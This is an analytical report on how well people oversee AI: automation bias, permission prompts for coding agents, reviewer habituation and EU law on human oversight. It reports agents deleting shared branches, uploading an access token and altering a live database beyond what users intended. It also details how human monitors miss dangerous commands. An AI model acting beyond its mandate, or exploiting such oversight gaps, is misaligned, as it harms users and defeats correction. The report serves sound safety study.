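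Physicians given accurate advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Again, the comparison is with good advice rather than no advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Other studies have separated the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than having no advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from 2001 among pilots dealing with ice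 on an aircraft. Compared with unaided pilots, those with an automated aid did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit.

So wrong advice can do more than fail to help. It can lead people away from a correct answer they would otherwise have reached.

### Experience, training and workload

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more advanced residents were much less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). That estimate is probably imprecise because the sample was so small, and the residents judged written descriptions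 rather than images.

Experts seem to lose some of this protection just outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer has enough general skill to feel competent but may not know which mistakes to look for. Agents make this situation common because people use them partly to do work they couldn't do alone.

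General warnings don't seem to be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had just spent 20 hours learning about AI and were still misled, though the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped somewhat. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that instructions and simple practice don't prevent automation bias. First-hand experience of failures looks more promising, since people who had seen the life-support aid fail were more likely to check its diagnoses.

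There is less evidence on time pressure than on workload. In the 1993 experiment, complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do and disappeared when they didn't. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found that mental load makes automation bias worse, although the bias also occurs when people have only one task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when advice is harder to verify. But workload differs from time pressure, since a person can be overloaded without a deadline or hurried with only one task. The Pakistan trial gave both groups the same 75 minutes, so it can't show whether more time would have helped.

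People don't always check less when more is automated. In a 2002 experiment that Manzey and colleagues discuss, people spent more time verifying diagnoses when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. The possibility of an immediate consequence may have kept them alert. But they also had a fixed period to veto the action, so the extra checking may partly reflect the time available.

### Breast screening and other good results

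Some of the best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening, the same field as the 2023 experiment. MASAI was a large randomised trial in a Swedish public screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assessed each mammogram first. It sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists advice as they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

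Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* position paper reports that radiologists did 44% less reading, with no significant rise in false positives. The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between a mammogram judged clear and the next one. If radiologists had become complacent about mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk, the AI group should have had more interval cancers, but it had 12% fewer. Although that reduction could be due to chance, the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no worse.

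Non-randomised data from two large screening programmes show similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after Denmark's programme adopted AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

These results are consistent with the 2023 experiment, which tested how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong. The trials measured results over all cases, and in most of those the AI was presumably right or at least helpful. If only one in 100 suggestions in the experiment had been wrong, and the radiologists had responded as before, the very experienced ones would have rated about 82% of all the images correctly, almost as many as with a perfect AI. But they would still have misrated more than half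 of the images that came with wrong suggestions. A system can therefore improve the average result while its overseers remain poor at catching its errors.

This is good enough if the errors are ordinary ones, such as small cancers that two radiologists might also have missed. It is less reassuring if the AI makes rare but catastrophic mistakes and the human is there mainly to stop them.

Screening also has several features that make oversight easier:

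- **The evidence is already in view.** A radiologist has the image on the screen and needs no further search to question the AI's assessment. A programmer may have to open several files to find out what a command does.
- **Reading is the job.** Radiologists in a screening programme are there to examine images, and have no separate project that moves faster if they approve one quickly.
- **Suspicious cases get more attention.** MASAI kept the second radiologist for high-risk mammograms, so people spent their time where it was most likely to matter.
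- **Mistakes eventually come to light.** Programmes can count interval cancers and learn how many cancers the readers and the AI missed together.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, hid the AI's results from the radiologists while they read, so the results couldn't bias them. If the AI gave a high enough risk score, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything. Two radiologists and an AI together did better than two radiologists alone.

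Outside screening, overseers do sometimes catch an AI's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used a language model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted these, and they made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and when the cardiologists asked about a doubtful statement, AMIE would correct it. They were also working in their own specialty, on cases they had reason to examine closely.

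A person adds most when they know something the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the people were worse. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues on similar grounds that doctors who oversee a consistently better AI may make care worse. That argument concerns average performance, and a hospital might still want a doctor present to prevent a rare disaster. But the doctor would then be watching a system that is usually right for something that almost never happens, and people are most prone to complacency in that situation.

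## What people approve when they supervise AI agents

A programmer who supervises a coding agent is in much the same position as that doctor. Nearly every command the agent proposes is harmless, and the programmer is there partly to stop the rare one that isn't. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its models went further than the user intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, from a shared server. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database.

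Anthropic's own usage data for Claude Code is the largest source of information on how people respond to permission prompts. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. The company didn't explain how it calculated either figure. Its user base had grown quickly, so new users may account for some of the increase.

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see, and many had arranged to see fewer. The August announcement gave these figures:

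| How users avoided prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a standing rule that lets some shell commands run unasked | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had at some point switched prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Many of the standing rules were very broad. About 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had one that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent, since such a program can do nearly anything the user can. It is unclear from the wording whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The practice was spreading by about five percentage points every five weeks.

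In these figures, a large minority of sessions began with no human in the loop. The figures don't show how much of this is self-exemption, because they don't separate freelancers from team leaders who still make others answer prompts.

### Why a high approval rate can be reasonable

Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for that. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, someone who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of them, nearly the same as the 100% approved by someone who never looks. Users who refuse 3% may be refusing far more commands than are harmful.

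How much protection users provide depends on which commands they refuse. One user might stop three commands in 100 because they would delete something, and another might stop three in 100 because the agent is working on the wrong file. Both would have a 97% approval rate, but only the first would offer much protection against a destructive command.

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but like `npm test`, it runs whatever is in a script. All the reports involve damage, so they can't show how often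 prompts prevent it.

Programmers' own accounts suggest that their attention varies. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission prompts in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Checking selectively is a sensible way to save effort if people can recognise a risky request at a glance, but the `setup.py` example makes that doubtful.

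Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its commands more carefully than others do. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were somewhat more careful with riskier requests. Only 21% often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or outside services.

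### Plans get more scrutiny than commands

Before a larger task, Claude Code can present a plan and wait for approval. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for individual prompts, so they don't automatically approve everything they are shown.

However, the gap doesn't show that people review plans thirteen times as carefully. A plan contains many choices, any of which users may dislike, and they may reject it only to ask for a revision. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. But users are probably better equipped to judge plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan mostly concerns decisions users have kept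 for themselves, and they see it while they are thinking about the task, whereas a command usually concerns decisions they have already left to the agent.

Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) described deliberately spending time on a detailed plan so that agents could run "for days without interruption". One complained that agents were good at executing but bad at keeping to a product's direction over time, which a plan can help with.

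But a plan doesn't list every command, so approving it gives little protection against a harmful way of carrying it out. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete every branch on the shared server whose name matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Few people would have objected to the plan. The user needed to stop the deletion at the permission prompt, but prompts are the requests that users refuse least often.

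### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described to them as a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

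The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check that Anthropic offers as an alternative to prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
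|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, 943 would not have run. Adding the human reviewers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers added so little partly because they were less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it allowed, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Commands that are hard for the check to catch may also be hard for people to catch. A more attentive person who caught half of the 116 would have brought the combined rate to 94.5%.

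The calculation also assumes that testers would have behaved the same way if they had known about the check. They might have looked even less, trusting it to catch anything serious, or they might have looked more if it had left them only a few prompts to read.

### Approval fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

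Tiredness, which the name suggests, is only one possible cause. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester may also have learned that checking is unnecessary, as people did in the laboratory work on complacency. The experiment can't separate the two causes. A break might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it would do less for someone who had learned that prompts are never dangerous.

Practitioners describe approving requests out of fatigue, familiarity or haste. One told Salerno and colleagues that reading and approving each request was exhausting. Another had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided to read nothing, then tested the result and shipped it. One in three of those surveyed said they had become less careful with prompts over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore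 warn software designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may reflect only fatigue or a deadline.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people early and late. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the command's position. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

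### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let its agents run for longer. It published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default. It uses the same default for all Claude Code work inside the company, so it presumably believes its own findings, but its engineers also want speed. The announcement omits how many harmless commands the testers and the check refused. Without those numbers, the catch rates don't show how useful either reviewer was, because a reviewer could catch every harmful command by refusing everything.

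The testers may have reviewed less carefully than working programmers would, because the code wasn't their own and they had nothing to lose if it disappeared. In the review-effort model, a person who bears almost none of the loss has almost no reason to check. But the testers also knew that someone was judging their work, which should have made them more careful than a programmer working alone.

An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these. The one they allowed most often, with 30 of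 the 34 approving it, was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which would have done little harm. Excluding that call, they blocked about two thirds.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants |
|---|---|---|
| What they had to catch | One clearly dangerous command | Seven actions beyond the task, some of them harmless |
| Other prompts | Sometimes 50 or more beforehand | 11 for actions the task required |
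| How the prompt described the action | As a command | In plain language |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. They could see plainly what each action would do, and unwanted actions came up often. The 13.6% figure is therefore hard to treat as a general limit on human attention. It is better evidence of what happens when a single danger is hidden among many routine technical requests, which is the usual situation for a programmer.

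People may not notice when their oversight is weak. Yan also tested two arrangements in which participants decided on only some of the actions. One of these groups blocked considerably less than the group that decided on every action, yet participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The users had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm meant harm on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check.

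This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed them well. Because both figures are shares of flagged sessions, they don't show how common such harm is across all sessions in either mode.

### Human review for high-stakes changes

In March, Anthropic wrote that the automated check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, it still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.

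The experiment gives some reason to doubt this advice, since turning prompts back on doesn't make anyone read them. But it might still help, because someone who turns prompts on for one risky job has something to lose, knows that the next few prompts matter, and hasn't just clicked through dozens of others.

Some users do work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article by Anthropic, describes two of them. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, lets the agent work on his own code without approval prompts, but he checks each review it writes of colleagues' code before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when a session touches production systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Nobody has measured how many dangerous actions either engineer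 catches. The best available figure for fresh reviewers is the 17% from early in the testers' sessions, but those testers had no warning that the next prompt mattered.

High stakes don't reliably make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that developers working on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none.

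The second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Some developers may have learned of the risks because they approved actions carelessly. Whatever the reason, telling people their work is important probably won't be enough to make them read the prompts.

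### Experienced users interrupt more

The evidence so far concerns whether people stop an action before it happens, but they can also watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people watched and interrupted more as they gained experience, even as they gave up approving each action.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
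| Sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. For the first measure, newer users were those who had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and for the second, about ten. The 40% figure is for people who had completed about 750 sessions.

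Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users change how they oversee agents, moving from being a human in the loop to being a human on the loop. A more pessimistic interpretation is that they have abandoned oversight and interrupt only when the agent gets in their way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same figures less favorably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

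The rise in interruptions counts against complete abandonment, because someone who has stopped watching can't interrupt. But the figures have several other possible explanations:

- **Harder tasks.** Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on more difficult work, which needs more human input.
- **Default settings.** At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users approved actions one by one without having chosen to. They could also stop an action by refusing it, and had less need to interrupt.
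- **Different people.** The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, a person had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning.
- **Separate trends.** Both rates rise with experience, but the published figures don't show that the same people account for both. Some users may approve everything and walk away, while others keep the prompts and interrupt often.

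Longer turns could also explain part of the rise. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, each message from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, and each message from an expert about twelve. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by as much, interruptions would have fallen from about 1 per 100 actions to about 0.75. This comparison is rough, because novices at a task aren't the same people as newcomers to Claude Code, but a higher rate per turn needn't mean closer supervision of each action.

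### Does watching replace approving?

Interrupting an agent can adequately replace approving its actions only if users interrupt the dangerous actions they no longer see in prompts. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). None of these reasons is about preventing harm, though the list isn't exhaustive and some corrections may have averted damage.

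A person watching an agent may also be too slow to stop it. They can interrupt a long search through files, but a deletion or an upload may be over before they have read what the agent is doing. Watching therefore works better for an agent that is slowly going in the wrong direction than for one that does something irreversible in a second. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible, but an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day could still take a few of these.

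Wu and colleagues looked more directly at whether developers who give agents more freedom compensate by reviewing the remaining requests more closely or using more safeguards. Greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested, and it had no significant link with the use of any safeguard. The survey didn't report whether these developers also watched the agent more closely, so it only partly tests the change-of-method reading.

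Anthropic's data on its own employees point in a different direction from its data on customers. Between August and December 2025, employees' average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes. Oversight can therefore be good without a rising intervention rate, and we can't judge how well people are watching from the number of interventions alone.

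Independent records show that people do examine what agents produce. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 real sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs and may not be typical. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but in 45.7% of turns they used their next message to correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote remained in the version the user saved.

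Their attention protected against some problems better than others. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote virtually all the code the user kept. That code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, and an automated scanner counted the vulnerabilities, but the pattern fits the evidence on interruptions. People readily notice when an agent hasn't done what they wanted, but a program can do what they wanted and still have a security flaw.

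The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Many still check the direction and quality of the work, but after the agent acts instead of before. There is little evidence that this catches the dangerous commands they would otherwise have seen in an approval prompt.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Reviewers of finished code have more information and time than programmers facing a prompt, but their approval rates also rise with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of AI agents' pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's shared code. The reviewers worked on public GitHub projects and wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

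| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Typical wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The rise was larger between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The longer wait probably reflects a growing queue, since reviewers who spent the extra hours reading would presumably have left more comments.

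Yu and colleagues think habituation, meaning a weaker response to something familiar, explains this better than justified trust. They found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has no reason to comment. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less, the same pattern the study found. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code.

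Three other findings narrow the possible explanations. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' changes stayed about the same typical size, so they probably weren't getting easier to review. Approval also tracked each reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, which suggests that the reviewers changed rather than that the agents steadily improved. Even so, reviewers could have correctly learned which agents and which kinds of change to trust.

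Planting known faults in some of the agents' changes would help resolve this. If reviewers approved more changes as they gained experience but still caught as many of the planted faults, their trust would be justified. If they caught fewer, experience would have made them worse at reviewing.

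## What law and company policy require of overseers

The GitHub reviewers who approved more of the agents' changes over time broke no law, whether they had grown careless or were right to trust the agents. Few laws require anyone to check an AI system's work. Those that do mostly cover how organisations must set up a check, and contain much less about how carefully a person must carry it out.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, lending, policing and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. If a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants, the software firm is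 the provider and the chain is the deployer. The overseer is the employee the chain assigns to check the rankings.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. The duties for hiring, lending and the other listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers begin on 2 August 2028.

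### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which ones to put in place, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
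- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The AI Act is one of the few statutes that name a psychological bias, but its duty concerns only awareness of automation bias, and a warning on the screen might satisfy it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had just taken a 20-hour course on AI, and flawed advice still misled them. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act places the duty on the provider, although the bias depends partly on working conditions that only the deployer controls. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI.

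All five items on the list are abilities the overseer must have. An employee who wants to go home can have all five and still accept every ranking without reading it.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two qualified people have verified it separately, so one hurried person can't skip the check. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and those authorities are probably among the main users of these systems.

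### What the deployer must ensure

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

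These rules affect the supermarket's overseer only through the employer. The Article sets no minimum time for reviews, though one could argue that someone with 400 applications to check in an afternoon lacks the necessary support. It also doesn't require the overseer to be independent of the result. The chain could give the job to a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly, creating a user-overseer with a financial reason to hurry.

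The logs might show that somebody approved 400 rankings in ten minutes. But the Act requires the deployer to monitor the system and does not explicitly require it to monitor the overseer, so it's possible that nobody will check. If the chain instructs its recruiter to spend five minutes on each candidate and the recruiter spends five seconds, the recruiter has disobeyed the employer but has not personally broken Article 26.

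These rules usually don't cover a programmer who supervises a coding agent, because writing software is not one of the listed uses. The Act classifies systems mainly by the use their provider intends, so an agent meant for general programming doesn't become high-risk just because one of its commands could delete a hospital's database.

### When the human decision is a formality

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, deals more directly with overseers whose review is only a formality. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit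 consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on each decision. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the result. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

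The EU's Court of Justice took up a harder case that year. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies these scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency described its method only in outline and argued that the banks made the decisions. That argument would have left her in a legal gap, because SCHUFA's automated score would not count as a decision, and the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score had been calculated.

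In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives nominal oversight a legal consequence that it lacks under the AI Act. If a loan officer almost never departs from the credit score, the law can treat the decision as automated, which gives the applicant additional rights. But the corresponding duties fall on the company, so Article 22 doesn't make a loan officer who rushes personally liable.

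The SCHUFA test also measures how much weight the score carries, not how carefully the officer reviews the file. Under the test, an officer who studies every file and always agrees with the score looks the same as one who follows the score without opening any, just as a 97% approval rate can come from careful or careless programmers. A court can protect the applicant without knowing how careful the officer was, but an employer needs to know this to find out whether its overseers catch anything.

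Article 22 is also limited to significant decisions about a person that use personal data, so it doesn't apply when an agent deletes the wrong folder. Enforcement often starts with a complaint, but rejected applicants can't see how long anyone spent reviewing their file.

### Green's argument against human-oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these have a deeper problem. He examined 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 does, some emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

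Green thinks all of these require something people cannot do. In experiments, people follow algorithms that are wrong, override algorithms that are right, and struggle to tell the two situations apart. Many policies are written in the hope that explaining the algorithm's reasoning will help, but explanations can make things worse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

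Green also argues that an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm more easily if an official is supposed to catch its mistakes, because the agency can point to that official when critics object. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official. So a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none, because without it the agency might have had to improve the algorithm or give it up.

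In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, even though the defendant could not examine how the score worked. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges to use their discretion to correct for its faults, without evidence that they could.

Discretion can also introduce new faults. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' responses to identical risk scores varied with the defendant's race. The rules didn't ensure that judges recorded their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern appeared only in a later statistical analysis of many cases.

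### Institutional oversight and the replies to Green

Green would make the institution, rather than the individual official, the main check on an algorithm, and would have that check happen before anyone uses the algorithm rather than at each decision. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

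At present an agency can count a human reviewer as a safeguard until someone shows that the reviewer misses errors. Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof by requiring the agency to show beforehand that reviewers catch errors, for instance by planting some in a trial. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people caught 13.6% of them. A result like that would have counted against relying on permission prompts.

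Some critics dispute how general the failure is. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers and read fewer images. Green could accept this, because a screening programme with such results would pass his test. The critics' reply weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not the case for demanding evidence.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) says that for oversight to work, the overseer needs enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act deals mostly with power and information. A programmer who wants an agent to finish quickly may have plenty of both but lack fitting intentions, and no provision of Article 14 or 26 is aimed at that problem.

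A different defence of human review is that it could be worth having even if it made decisions no more accurate. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can listen and who will answer for the result. But the conversation becomes another formality unless that person is able and willing to change the outcome.

Green's alternative also depends on people. The officials who want the algorithm would write the case for it, and members of the public would have limited time to read it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (Laux, 2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies already do this with officials, for example by limiting their terms, requiring them to justify decisions, and having several people decide together.

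Lumbroso would have individual overseers record, for each important choice, what would have changed their decision, so that a third party can test it. Instead of just clicking "reject", the supermarket's recruiter would write that the applicant has no forklift licence and would have gone through with one. An auditor could then check whether the recruiter had also rejected applicants with a licence. The idea targets rubber-stamping well, but it adds work to every decision, and a hurried recruiter might let an AI write the reasons. Lumbroso's examples of it working come from his own projects and are not controlled tests.

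On the evidence so far, Green's argument is most convincing when a person has to spot rare errors among many correct outputs, and less convincing when the errors are visible and the reviewer has time. He designed his remedy for governments, which can refuse to adopt a system until someone has tested the oversight. A freelancer who installs a coding agent has no institution to do this for them.

### An AI company as its own overseer

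Companies that develop AI combine roles that a bank keeps apart. The same company wants the model, checks whether it is dangerous, and writes the policy that sets the limit on acceptable danger. It also uses its models to help build their successors. A safeguard that starts only when a model goes on sale may come too late, because the model may already have done months of work inside the company.

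*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of reaching the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one.

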